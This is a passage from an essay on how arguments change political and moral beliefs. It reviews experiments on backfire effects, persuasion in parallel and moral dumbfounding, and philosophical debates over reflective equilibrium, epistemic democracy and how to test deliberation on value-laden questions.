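| Chance that the study finding deterrence is sound | 60% | 34% |
| Chance that the study finding none is sound | 34% | 60% |
| Belief in deterrence at the start | 80% | 20% |
| After reading only the study that found deterrence | 90% | 37% |
| After reading only the study that found none | 63% | 10% |
| After reading both | 80% | 20% |

Like the Stanford students, both consider the study that agrees with them more likely to be sound, although neither wants a particular answer. A study is more likely to be wrong if it contradicts something that is probably true. The opponent thinks the study that contradicts her view is probably unsound, but it still raises her belief in deterrence from 20% to 37%. So a low rating for a piece of evidence doesn't mean it had no effect.

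In this example, both people end up where they began after reading the two studies. The Stanford students said they had moved further apart, which looks more like bias. But Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even this is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence. Suppose reported burglaries rise after a town introduces new patrols. Someone who thinks patrols encourage victims to come forward may take the rise as a sign that the patrols are working, while someone who thinks victims always report burglaries will take it as a sign that the patrols are failing. The two people move in opposite directions because they have different beliefs about what makes reported burglaries rise.

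Partisans may still be biased. The example takes the supporter's 80% as given, but that figure may itself be the result of years of motivated reasoning. A researcher who sees only how the two sides rate a study, or how they read a table, cannot tell which explanation is right.

Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate political loyalty from prior belief by measuring what people already believed about the topic. Controlling for these beliefs reduced the advantage of a politically convenient answer only from 9.3 points to 8.1. An answer that matched people's prior beliefs had a further advantage of 6 points. This is some evidence that loyalty has an effect of its own, but a short survey question measures beliefs imperfectly, so some of the 8.1 points may come from beliefs it missed. A cleaner test would change what people want to be true without changing what they believe, which is hard with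 a topic like gun control.

### Opposed groups usually move the same way

If political loyalty completely controlled how people judge evidence, good arguments against their side would fail or even strengthen their original view. Researchers call the second outcome backlash or a backfire effect. The Stanford students reported this effect, but the experiment had two weaknesses. The students estimated how much their own views had changed, and all of them read both studies, so Lord and colleagues had no comparison group.

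Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online in 2014. Much like the original students, the 118 people who read both studies preferred the one on their own side, and supporters and opponents said their views had moved in opposite directions. But Guess and Coppock had also randomly assigned other people to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. When they compared these groups, both supporters and opponents had moved in the direction of the evidence they had read. People who say that a study made them more sure of their view may partly be telling the researcher which side they are on.

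Some people become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but Kuhn and Lao found in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that this was infrequent. They distinguished it from a change that can look similar, in which someone with no particular view forms a moderate one.

Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people on 52 issues. They chose polarized issues on which they thought backlash was most likely, but found none. Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections of false claims significantly improved the beliefs of liberals on 85% of issues, of moderates on 96% and of conservatives on 83%. People's politics had only a small effect on how much their beliefs changed.

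In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock reports the same pattern for opinions about policy. In one experiment, people read a newspaper article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator who wanted to replace the American tax code with a single rate of 14.5%. Coppock compared their support for a flat tax, on a scale from 1 to 7, with that of people who had not read the article.

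| Effect of reading the article | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 860 members of the public | +1.13 | +0.54 |
| 518 policy professionals | +0.52 | +0.29 |

All four groups moved towards the flat tax, although the change among Democratic professionals was small enough to be due to chance. Coppock calls this "persuasion in parallel", because people on both sides move in the same direction by roughly similar amounts. Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats, though, so the two parties ended up further apart than before.

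The odds formula used earlier for Ben and his newspaper article shows how people can learn from the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose one person is 80% sure of a claim, another is 20% sure, and both see evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The first person's odds go from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1, or 92%. The second person's go from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, or 43%. Both respond perfectly to the evidence, but they still disagree about whether the claim is probably true. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would bring the doubter to 69%.

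Real arguments are usually much weaker. According to Coppock, a newspaper article or a video typically moves opinion by about five percentage points, and only a third to a half of the effect remains after 10 days. As a rough comparison, evidence that moves someone from 50% to 55% is about 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A person who starts at 20% would need seven such arguments to reach 50%, assuming the arguments were independent and the person forgot none of them. So someone who stops trying to persuade an opponent after one conversation may blame stubbornness when the argument was weak.

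People can move in the same direction and still be biased. Suppose the doubter dislikes the claim and treats the evidence as only one and a half times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. She then moves from 20% to 27%, when she should have reached 43%. Because she still moved toward the claim, an experimenter would see no backlash. To produce backlash, she would have to treat evidence for the claim as evidence against it. The experiments show that this is rare, but milder discounting could be common. Perhaps it is why Democrats moved less than Republicans after reading the senator's article, or they may just have found his reasons weaker.

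### How much of the problem remains

Political loyalty probably does distort how people read evidence, but the effect looks modest. In the sample that Stagnaro and colleagues tested, people were about nine percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their political side, or slightly less after allowing for prior beliefs. In Yu and Opfer's experiment, showing the data as bars instead of a table raised accuracy by 13 points. The comparison is loose because the samples differed, but it suggests that making evidence easier to understand may help at least as much as making people less partisan. There is also little reason left to think that better reasoners are generally more biased.

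Party labels may be a bigger problem than arguments. Coppock makes an exception for messages that tell people which groups support a policy. When Americans learn that Republicans in Congress favour a bill, support usually rises among Republicans and falls among Democrats. His experiments mostly test arguments and facts without such labels, but in ordinary politics people often learn who is on which side before they hear any reasons. Identity-protective cognition would be most likely then. Kahan and colleagues do not expect better science teaching to end the disputes, so they want to keep factual questions from becoming symbols of group loyalty.

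Even without labels, persuasion in parallel is encouraging only if the arguments are sound. Wood and Porter gave people true corrections, so people who accepted them became more accurate. But the flat-tax article in Coppock's work moved readers even though he describes it as lacking strong evidence for its claims. If people drift a little towards whatever they have just read, a false argument can move as many people away from the truth as a true one moves towards it, leaving a truth advantage of zero. To find out whether political argument favours the truth, researchers would have to give people comparable arguments for right and wrong answers, as Trouche and colleagues did with puzzles.

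They could do this for the effect of a gun ban on crime, which has a correct answer even if nobody is sure of it. Whether the ban is worth having also depends on how much freedom people are willing to give up for safety, so they could not do it for that question.

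## What do arguments do to moral judgments?

Whether a gun ban is worth the loss of freedom is partly a moral question, and psychologists disagree about how much arguments affect moral judgments. Three claims are easy to confuse: that arguments change people's minds, that good arguments do so more than bad ones, and that people end up with better views. Results from the married-person puzzle supported all three, since the argument persuaded many people when it was sound and almost nobody when it wasn't, and it led to the correct answer. Most experiments on moral judgments test only whether arguments change people's minds.

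### Judges and lawyers

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) argued that intuitions usually cause moral judgments, and that reasoning comes afterwards, if someone asks for a justification. For decades, most moral psychologists had thought that people weigh harm, rights and fairness before they reach a verdict. Haidt used "moral intuition" to mean a verdict of good or bad that appears suddenly in the mind, without any awareness of the steps that led to it. He argued that the reasoning that follows is mostly a search for points in the verdict's favour.

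Haidt allows that people sometimes reason their way to a new moral view on their own, but he thinks this is rare and happens mainly when the first intuition is weak. He describes how people judge without recommending it, and he accepts that intuitions often lead to bad policy. He offers the theory as a plausible alternative, not an established fact.

Other people play a larger part in his theory. A speaker's reasons can set off a new intuition in the listener, for example by getting her to imagine being the victim. The speaker's verdict can also influence her even if he gives no reasons. If a friend complains that Robert treated her badly, most people take her side without wondering what Robert would say, unless Robert is a friend too.

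This implies that two people discussing a moral question will probably move closer together if at least one of them starts without a strong intuition. If both start with strong and opposite intuitions, as in many arguments about abortion, reasons will have little effect and may drive them further apart. It also makes consensus hard to interpret. When friends agree on a moral question after an hour's talk, either the arguments or the friendships could be responsible.

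### Julie and Mark

Haidt's best-known evidence comes from people's responses to a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who have sex while on holiday. The siblings use two forms of contraception. They enjoy the experience but decide not to repeat it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say this was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They say the siblings will suffer emotionally, although in the story they don't. Eventually many say they can't explain why it is wrong but just know that it is, a state Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

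The original study was Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), *Moral dumbfounding*, a departmental report never published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its participants were only about 30 University of Virginia students. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes the design. Students judged the incest story, a story about cannibalism, and one about a man who can save his wife only by stealing a drug. The experimenters also dipped a sterilised cockroach in juice and asked the students to drink it, and asked them to sign away their souls. The experimenters expected the students to reason in the ordinary way about the stolen drug, and to react strongly but without reasons to everything else.

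An interviewer then argued against whatever the students said. At first 20% thought that Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong, and by the end 32% did. If nobody moved the other way, the interviewer won over about one in seven of the students who had condemned the siblings, though writers usually stress the 68% who held out.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, replied that people who condemn the siblings do have reasons, and that the interviewer had ruled them out. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20).

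Next they interviewed 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved of what the siblings did. These students could choose reasons from a list, which included the risk of harm as well as actual harm. The difference matters because a drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something wrong. The interviewer then told most of them that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of them changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they chose fell from 2.0 to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 students endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. These answers made them look dumbfounded, but all 21 then said they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most explained that they had felt pressured to drop their reasons, or had thought they were supposed to assume that nobody came to harm.

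In a third study, of 53 students, only 14 both believed that the siblings would be unharmed and held that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if someone gets hurt. These 14 had no reason to condemn Julie and Mark, and 10 of them didn't. The researchers interviewed the other four. One changed her verdict, one gave up the principle about harm, and one said he had only meant that society disapproves. The fourth stuck to his verdict and could not or would not resolve the conflict. Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53. One in 14, which is still low, seems fairer because the other 39 could not have counted as dumbfounded whatever they said.

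But the students may have expected harm because they had already condemned the siblings. Haidt had made the same point about opponents of abortion, who tend to think that life begins at conception. That belief could be a justification for their opposition rather than its cause. Royzman and colleagues accept that people may infer harm from wrongness, but answer that someone who sincerely expects harm has a reason, wherever the expectation came from. This is a good answer to the claim that people have no reasons, but it doesn't refute Haidt's broader claim that the reasons come after the judgment.

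Researchers also still find moral dumbfounding. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, repeated the interviews with four stories. The rate of admitting to having no reason was 17%, and the rate of simply declaring the act wrong was 9%. In computer versions, the rate of admissions was 20% among students and 16% among people recruited online. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, report that the criteria Royzman and colleagues used to exclude people had a false exclusion rate of 50%. McHugh's team developed criteria with a rate below 10% and still found some dumbfounded people.

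They also have an explanation for it. People can learn to treat an act as wrong by repeatedly reacting to it the same way, without ever discussing why, and this is especially likely with taboos. In 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults, without debating the petitioner's arguments. Someone who has learned a moral rule this way may be unable to defend it when challenged. The rule may still have good grounds, just as most people are right that a zip works even though they would struggle to explain how.

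### Strong arguments and weak ones

If only a minority are dumbfounded, most people have reasons that an argument could address. In a 2011 paper defending moral reasoning, Mercier agreed that people often use it to justify what they already feel or to excuse their own bad behaviour. But he also expected people to judge each other's arguments well, which would let groups converge on better moral judgments.

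Haidt and Mercier therefore agree that moral reasoning works mostly between people, but they disagree about how it persuades. Haidt thinks a reason persuades by triggering a new feeling in the listener, which a bad argument could do as well as a good one. According to Mercier, listeners weigh the reason itself, so strong arguments should persuade them more than weak ones.

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, tested how an argument's strength affects moral judgment, using a story about incest between consenting adult siblings. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument that the incest was acceptable, and the experimenters varied how long they had to think about it. The argument's strength affected their judgments only when they had time to think, as one would expect if they were weighing the argument.

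Herec and colleagues (2022) could not reproduce this in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*. They ran the experiment twice with Czech students, giving some two minutes to reflect and others none. In the first experiment, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the extra time affected judgments. In the second, with 717, the strength of the argument had a very small effect, which was the same whether or not students had time to reflect. They conclude that the original effect either does not exist or depends on features of the setting or the sample.

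This is weak support for the idea that good moral arguments persuade people more, but the siblings' case may be a poor test. A reader who expects the siblings to regret what they did has reason to resist an argument that assumes they won't. It is also harder to say what makes an argument strong when it is moral rather than logical. When Trouche and colleagues altered the married-person puzzle, anyone could check that the argument no longer worked. With a moral argument, the researchers have to decide which version is stronger, and participants may disagree.

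Asking people to reflect, without giving them an argument, has no dependable effect. In another experiment, Paxton and colleagues had people solve three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers before judging moral dilemmas. Those who had done the puzzles gave more utilitarian answers, meaning they were more willing to accept harm to one person for a better overall result. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to repeat this experiment, and both failed.

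The wider literature is similar. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) cites a systematic review by Rehren in which most experiments that encouraged or prevented reflection found no significant effect on moral judgments. It also cites a 2018 study by Stanley and colleagues as evidence that moral arguments have quite limited power. When reflection does have an effect, it isn't always the one Paxton and colleagues expected. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports an experiment in which thinking about reasons made people pay more attention to moral norms but no more attention to consequences.

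### A single counterexample

People may find it easier to dismiss someone else's argument than a conflict between two of their own beliefs. Most people strongly endorse the principle that in life-or-death situations one should do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) challenged this principle by having people judge a case in which someone could save five dying patients by killing one person and transplanting the organs. Almost everyone thinks the killing would be wrong, but the principle seems to require it.

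In the first experiment, 195 people judged six short stories online. For some, the last story was the transplant case, which the control group never saw. Everyone then rated their agreement with the principle, among other statements, on a slider without numbers, to make it hard to repeat their answer from memory. About six hours later, 67 of them came back and rated it again. A second experiment added people who rated the principle only in the later session.

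The table shows how often a randomly chosen member of the control group would agree with the principle more than a randomly chosen person who had read the transplant case. If the case had no effect, the figure would be 50%. (The figures for the first experiment are conversions from standardised differences of 0.79 and 0.59, and assume bell-shaped distributions.)

| | Straight away | About six hours later |
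|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 71% | 66% |
| Second experiment, rated twice | 82% | 80% |
| Second experiment, rated only later | – | 67% |

These effects are large by the standards of the field. The last row is the most convincing, because people who had not yet rated the principle could not have been sticking to an earlier answer. The main weakness is that about two thirds of the participants never returned. Their ratings in the first session were similar to those of the people who did return, which is reassuring, but the remaining groups were small.

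It is less clear what changed. Someone who agrees with using "whatever means necessary" may not be thinking of killing an innocent person, and Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have read the principle more mildly. The transplant case may have shown these participants what the principle implied without changing what they valued. Changing their answers would still be a sensible response to a relevant reason. But the control group read an irrelevant story rather than a misleading counterexample, so the experiment can't show whether people would have resisted one.

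Consistency alone also doesn't determine which of two conflicting beliefs a person should give up. Horne's participants kept their verdict on the transplant and became less sure of the principle. They could have kept the principle and concluded that the killing was justified, as some utilitarians would. The two women whom Royzman and colleagues interviewed about Julie and Mark faced the same kind of choice, and one changed her verdict while the other changed her principle.

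### Which case comes first

If people revise their views by comparing cases, the order of the cases may influence the views they reach. Psychologists have mostly studied this with hypothetical cases about a runaway trolley. In one, a bystander can save five people by pulling a switch that diverts the trolley towards one person. In another, he can save them only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. According to *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, most people approve of pulling the switch and disapprove of pushing the man.

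In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave people cases of both types in varying order. According to Rehren and Blunden, people who read a pushing case first rated the switch case about half a point worse on a seven-point scale than people who read the switch case first, and were more likely to give the two cases the same rating. Training in philosophy does not seem to prevent this, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found order effects among professional philosophers in their 2012 and 2015 studies.

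The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar regard such results as evidence of good reasoning. On their account, someone who has just condemned the push sees no moral difference between it and the switch, and so judges the switch more harshly. Rehren and Blunden are unconvinced, because Campbell and Kumar offer no direct evidence for this account and other researchers have proposed rival explanations. One is that the first story draws readers' attention to a particular causal link, such as the one between the act and the death, and they then focus on the same link in the next story.

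Some order effects are harmless. Someone who has already read about the push has information that someone who starts with the switch lacks, and may reasonably judge the switch differently. The effect is much harder to defend if it lasts after both people have considered both cases, because they then have the same information and only the order could explain their disagreement. An arguer could exploit such an effect by choosing which case to present first, without saying anything false.

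### A semester of moral philosophy

Most of these experiments lasted a few minutes, which their critics say is too short to test moral reasoning fairly. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (*Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, 2023) therefore compared 137 Princeton students taking an introductory course in moral philosophy with 62 students who weren't. At the start and end of the semester, the students judged issues such as eating meat, abortion, euthanasia and reparations for slavery on a seven-point scale. The course presented arguments on both sides.

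The philosophy students changed their views by 0.26 points more per issue than the other students did, and were more likely to switch sides. This is a modest effect for a whole semester. The students had chosen their own courses, but Oktar and colleagues found no systematic differences between the groups in initial views or in personality measures such as open-mindedness.

The students also rated how much each judgment relied on intuition and on deliberation. Compared with the others, the philosophy students came to rely more on deliberation and less on intuition, and they became more confident. Students who reported relying less on intuition tended to have changed their views more. Students who reported deliberating more also tended to have become more confident in their views, but they had not changed them more. Oktar and colleagues conclude that the course worked by making students doubt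 their intuitions.

The numbers only partly support this. For each point that a student's reliance on intuition fell, her views tended to change by only 0.04 points more. Reliance on intuition fell by 0.23 points more among the philosophy students than among the others, which at that rate would explain about 0.01 of the 0.26 points. This estimate is probably too low, because the link was stronger among philosophy students, especially those who had relied heavily on intuition at first, but it leaves most of the change unexplained. Oktar and colleagues also had half of the philosophy students reflect each week on how intuition can bias judgment, and this had almost no detectable effect.

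Another problem with asking people how they reached a judgment is that they may not know. In Trouche and colleagues' syllogism experiment, about half the participants failed to notice that the experimenters had credited them with an answer they never gave, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. People who don't recognise their own answer may not be reliable about how they reached it. A student who has just spent a semester on philosophical arguments also has an obvious reason to report that she now deliberates.

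### Did their views get better?

Some courses in professional ethics seem to improve students' judgments. Oktar and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which found overall effects of 0.29 standard deviations for business ethics courses and 0.48 for science ethics courses. Students became more aware of ethical issues and more likely to give the appropriate answer to questions such as whether to run a study without approval from an ethics board. The profession's rules provide something like an answer key, though only for people who accept them.

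Many philosophers make the larger claim that moral reasoning helped bring about changes such as the abolition of slavery and the decline of prejudice against gay people. Rehren and Blunden examined the evidence for this and found it inadequate. Giving up the belief that slavery is just is a much bigger change than a shift of half a point on a seven-point scale. Moving from 2 to 6 would take eight such shifts, all lasting and in the same direction. Small changes may well accumulate, but Rehren and Blunden know of no studies that have followed people for long enough to find out, or that have measured how often people reason about morality in everyday life.

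The historical evidence has different gaps. Suppose that over 50 years, 30 people in a village of 100 learn more about a minority, and 30 people come to treat it as equal. If they are the same 30, perhaps they reconsidered because of what they learned. But the totals would be the same if the people who learned more were not the people who changed their attitude, in which case nobody reasoned from the new facts to the new view. Even if they were the same people, their attitude may have changed first and made them curious. According to a review that Rehren and Blunden cite, contact between groups reduces prejudice mainly by making people less anxious and more empathetic, and what they learn about the other group seems to matter less.

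Rehren and Blunden can assume that the end of slavery was an improvement, because hardly anyone now disputes it. Oktar and colleagues could not assume that a shift in either direction on abortion or eating meat would be an improvement, so they measured how far students' views had moved and did not predict the direction.

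## What could count as getting a value-laden question right?

Researchers can measure some effects of moral argument without a standard for better and worse views. Suppose people answer a yes-or-no moral question and then read one argument against their own answer. Of those who said yes, 30% switch to no, and of those who said no, 10% switch to yes. The truth advantage is the wrong-to-right rate minus the right-to-wrong rate, so it is +20 percentage points if the right answer is no and −20 if the right answer is yes. The experimenter knows how much more persuasive the argument for no was, but not whether switching to no was an improvement.

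### Facts, ideal conditions and attitudes

On the simplest view, there are moral facts, and an answer is right if it fits them. In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher Estlund (2008) points out that this view can assume very little: if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. Anyone who thinks some things are unjust accepts moral truth in this minimal sense. The truth advantage in the example is then either +20 or −20, even if no one can find out which.

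Other philosophers say that the right answer is the one people would give under ideal conditions. Some imagine an ideal observer who knows all the relevant facts and favours nobody. John Rawls instead described a process in which a person starts with her own judgments about cases, compares them with her general principles, and adjusts either until the two fit together. He called this state reflective equilibrium. His 1971 book *A Theory of Justice* made the method famous, and according to the encyclopedia entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is standard practice in moral and political philosophy.

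If each person's right answer is the one she would reach in her own reflective equilibrium, two people can both be right and still disagree. The size of the truth advantage is then uncertain too. Suppose 100 people said yes and 100 said no in the example, and 60 of the 200 would change their answer after full reflection. The argument moved 40 people, and the size of the advantage depends on how many of them were among those 60.

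| | Argument moves mostly people who would change on reflection | Argument moves mostly other people |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right, by the person's own standard | 33 of 60 (55%) | 7 of 60 (12%) |
| Right to wrong, by the person's own standard | 7 of 140 (5%) | 33 of 140 (24%) |
| Truth advantage | +50 points | −12 points |

An experimenter would see the same number of people switch in each direction in both cases.

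Treating reflective equilibrium as the standard also faces a serious objection. In 2010 the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that someone could carry out the method perfectly and still end up with an unreasonable view. They imagined a person who starts out convinced that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. If he is calm, confident and well informed, and adjusts his other beliefs to fit this one, his final view may be entirely coherent.

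Rawls did exclude from reflective equilibrium the judgments people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. One possible reply is that a morality of random killing would keep everyone too frightened to use the method, so a person who thinks he ought to use it has a reason to reject that morality. But this reply wouldn't rule out a view that was cruel only to a small minority and left everyone else calm. A defender of reflective equilibrium could accept that such a view is right for the person who holds it, or could require reasonable starting judgments, which would take a standard of reasonableness that comes from somewhere other than coherence.

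Expressivists hold that value judgments express attitudes instead of describing facts. On this view, someone who says that lying is wrong is expressing disapproval of lying. Many expressivists still talk of moral truth, because they think "it is true that lying is wrong" is just another way of saying "lying is wrong". Two researchers who agreed about all the data would then report different truth advantages, +20 for the one who favours "no" and −20 for the one who favours "yes", only because their attitudes to the question differ.

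Some improvements are uncontroversial on all three views. For example, if someone opposes a policy only because she misread a number, correcting her mistake improves her position. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, a defence of Rawls's approach, goes further and says that a judgment based on a factual error cannot count as a considered judgment.

### Can a procedure supply its own standard?

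Democratic theorists have argued for decades about whether a decision is right simply because people reached it fairly. Estlund's main objection to this view is that flipping a coin is fair too, because everyone has the same chance of changing the result, which is zero. A coin is also much cheaper than an election, yet hardly anyone would accept laws made this way. Estlund suggests that we want decisions to reflect people's views because we expect those views to be at least somewhat more intelligent than a random choice. That expectation makes sense only if some decisions are better than others by a standard independent of the procedure.

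One could reply that a vote, unlike a coin flip, usually picks what most people think best, and that this is valuable even if they are mistaken. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron adds that a large assembly shows citizens respect by hearing their views. Estlund doubts that a hearing would still show people a kind of respect that a lottery does not if everyone's views were no better than random and discussion did not improve them. Someone on the losing side might answer that she would still rather have had her say.

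Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher most closely associated with public deliberation, also denies that any standard stands above the political process. On Estlund's reading, however, Habermas holds that a decision is legitimate if it could have come from an ideal discussion, in which participants had all the information and unlimited time and were moved only by reasons. A real parliament can depart from what those participants would decide, so Habermas does have an independent standard. It is much like the ideal-conditions view, applied to a group.

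Estlund needs only a modest claim about how often democracies get things right. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he compares them to juries. A jailer should not free a prisoner just because he thinks the jury made a mistake, but the verdict would not bind him if juries convicted at random. Landemore made the stronger claim in 2012 that democracy can outperform rule by experts, partly because people who think differently often solve problems better than very clever people who think alike.

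Both positions face an objection from Peter (2016), in *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*. Suppose a town will build a bridge if and only if the design is stable, and the town engineer can tell whether it is. A vote would be pointless. More generally, if someone has the authority to say which decision is correct, the town should just ask her, and any case for voting must rest on something other than accuracy. Peter thinks accuracy counts in favour of democracy only where nobody has that authority. Estlund answers that being right doesn't entitle a person to rule, especially over people who could reasonably doubt her expertise. If he is correct, a question can have a right answer even though nobody is entitled to impose it.

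But a standard is little use to a researcher if nobody can apply it. Williams (2025), in *Does this democracy work?*, compares the problem to testing the first thermometers. Chemists had to know that a thermometer was accurate before using it to measure the temperature of water, but to check its accuracy they had to know the temperature. Similarly, we would need to know that an election was reliable to conclude that its result was just, but to check its reliability we would need to know which result was just.

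Assuming that voters are slightly better than chance doesn't solve this problem, because small errors in that assumption matter too much. If 1,001 people vote independently and each has a 51% chance of choosing the better of two options, the majority will be right about 74% of the time, but if each has a 49% chance, that falls to about 26%. Williams warns of "Trojan horse" arguments, which disguise someone's private interest as a matter of justice. If such an argument lowered each voter's chance of being right from 51% to 49%, it would turn a fairly good procedure into a bad one.

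*Epistemic Democracy Without Truth* (Fuerstein, 2019) describes an alternative from the philosopher John Dewey, who measured a decision's success by how satisfied people were with it on reflection. We can at least observe satisfaction, but people can become satisfied with a bad decision, for example because they have got used to it or because those it harmed have moved away.

### Should the city ban cars from its centre?

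Many value-laden questions have parts that researchers can check. To decide whether a city should ban cars from its centre, people need forecasts of what the ban would do and weights that say how much each effect matters. In a simple model, a person's support for the ban is

*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + *w*₃*f*₃ + …,

where each *f* is the forecast size of an effect and each *w* is how much one unit of it matters to her, with a minus sign if she thinks it bad. Here are two residents, Dina and Erik, who agree on three invented forecasts for the first year.

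| Forecast | Dina's weight | Dina's score | Erik's weight | Erik's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 fewer serious injuries | +3 per injury avoided | +60 | +1 per injury avoided | +20 |
| Shops lose $4 million in sales | −5 per million | −20 | −10 per million | −40 |
| Disabled residents' trips take 10 minutes longer | −2 per minute | −20 | −2 per minute | −20 |
| Total | | +20 | | −40 |

Dina supports the ban and Erik opposes it, although they expect the same effects. Argument about the facts can still lead them to agree. Suppose a shopkeeper from a city that already has a ban convinces them that sales will rise by $1 million. Dina's total becomes +45 and Erik's +10, so both support the ban without having changed their values.

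Researchers can check whether the shopkeeper's argument brought Dina and Erik closer to the truth. They could ask people before and after a discussion how likely it is that sales will rise in the first year, wait a year, and score each forecast by

(*p* − *x*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if sales rise and 0 if they don't. Lower scores are better. Someone who goes from 40% to 70% improves her score from 0.36 to 0.09 if sales rise, and worsens it from 0.16 to 0.49 if they don't. Over many such questions, the average change in score would show whether discussion favours the truth.

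This works only if the city introduces the ban, because otherwise nobody finds out what it would have done. Even if the ban goes ahead, sales might have risen anyway, so researchers would need to compare the city with similar cities that did not introduce a ban to learn what it caused.

We can't score the weights against events in the same way. If injuries fall by exactly 20, both residents' forecasts were perfect, but we have learned nothing about whether an avoided injury should count for 3 or for 1. Researchers can still check whether a person's weights are consistent with their other judgments. Dina's weights imply that she would give up as much as $12 million in shop sales to prevent 20 serious injuries. If she rejects another measure that would prevent 20 serious injuries at a cost of $10 million in sales, and has no other objection to it, she has contradicted herself. But she could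 resolve the contradiction by either changing her weights or accepting the measure.

Choosing which effects to list also involves values. If the list leaves out night-shift workers, who have no bus home, every forecast on it could be accurate and the total could still be badly misleading. Some people would reject the whole calculation because they think disabled residents have a right to reach the centre that no increase in shop sales could outweigh.

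A group that forecasts well may still give things the wrong weights. A panel of shop owners might forecast sales, injuries and journey times better than anyone else in the city but care too much about sales. They could learn from each wrong forecast, but nothing has ever happened that would show them their weights were wrong. Good forecasters may tend to be open-minded and honest, which would probably help them weigh things fairly. But we can't tell how strong this link is without scoring at least some people's weights, which we have no way to do. Peter's engineer can settle the question of the bridge because only its stability matters. If the bridge would also put a school playground in permanent shade, she is no better placed than the parents to say how much that matters.

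### Five tests without an answer key

Tests of a discussion procedure on a value-laden question can expose a bad procedure, but they cannot show that a procedure leads to the right answer. Comparing two thermometers in water of unknown temperature has the same limitation. If the readings differ, at least one thermometer is wrong, but if they match, both may be right or they may share a fault.

The easiest test is to change the order of the arguments. Researchers randomly assign people to hear the case for option A either first or second. If 64% choose A after hearing its case first and only 41% after hearing it second, at least 23% of people would have answered differently if they had heard the same arguments in the other order. (With 200 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 10 points. With 20 in each, it would be about 30, and the difference could easily be due to chance.)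 In this example, A has a majority in only one order, so whoever sets the order decides the outcome. Psychologists have found order effects in moral judgments even among professional philosophers, so the test is worth running. But a procedure will pass it if nobody listens to the arguments, or if the briefing makes a weak case for B in both orders.

A second check is whether people who start on opposite sides end up closer together. If supporters and opponents hear the same arguments and finish where they began, their starting views may have determined how they judged the arguments. But social pressure or a slanted briefing can also make people converge, and the Dallas figures could not rule that out. A good procedure can fail this test too. If Dina and Erik would still weigh injuries and sales differently after unlimited reflection, they should still disagree at the end.

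Asking people again a month later can reveal answers that depended on a passing mood or a wish to please the moderator. Researchers have to follow individuals, because support for option A can stay at 60% even if 20 people in every 100 switch to it and another 20 switch away. They also need a control group, since some people change their answers for no particular reason. People may also give the same answer twice because they remember it or have defended it in public. Questioning some people only in the later session, as Horne and colleagues did, prevents this. A stable view may still be a bad one, since the effects of successful propaganda can last for decades.

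Researchers can also present the best argument against people's conclusions. This exposes conclusions that survived only because nobody had raised the obvious objection, which can easily happen in a like-minded group. Sincere opponents should choose the argument, not devil's advocates. Stubborn people will pass this test without thinking. To detect this, researchers could give other participants a version of the argument with an obvious arithmetic mistake. If people reject both versions, they are probably not listening, and if they accept both, they are too easily persuaded.

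The last test is whether the result changes when the advocates swap sides. Estlund observes that when everyone has an equal chance to influence a discussion, people who are better at persuading others will get their way more often. Suppose that 65% of one audience chooses A when Farah argues for it and Gus argues against it, but only 45% of a similar audience does when they swap sides. The 20-point difference is due to Farah's greater skill. If the advocates were equally skilled, swapping them should make no difference. The average of the two results is 55% for A, which suggests that A has a small advantage apart from the advocates' skill. But A may just be easier to argue for, as higher awards seem to have been in the mock juries that considered punitive damages. Matching the advocates' skill would not remove that advantage.

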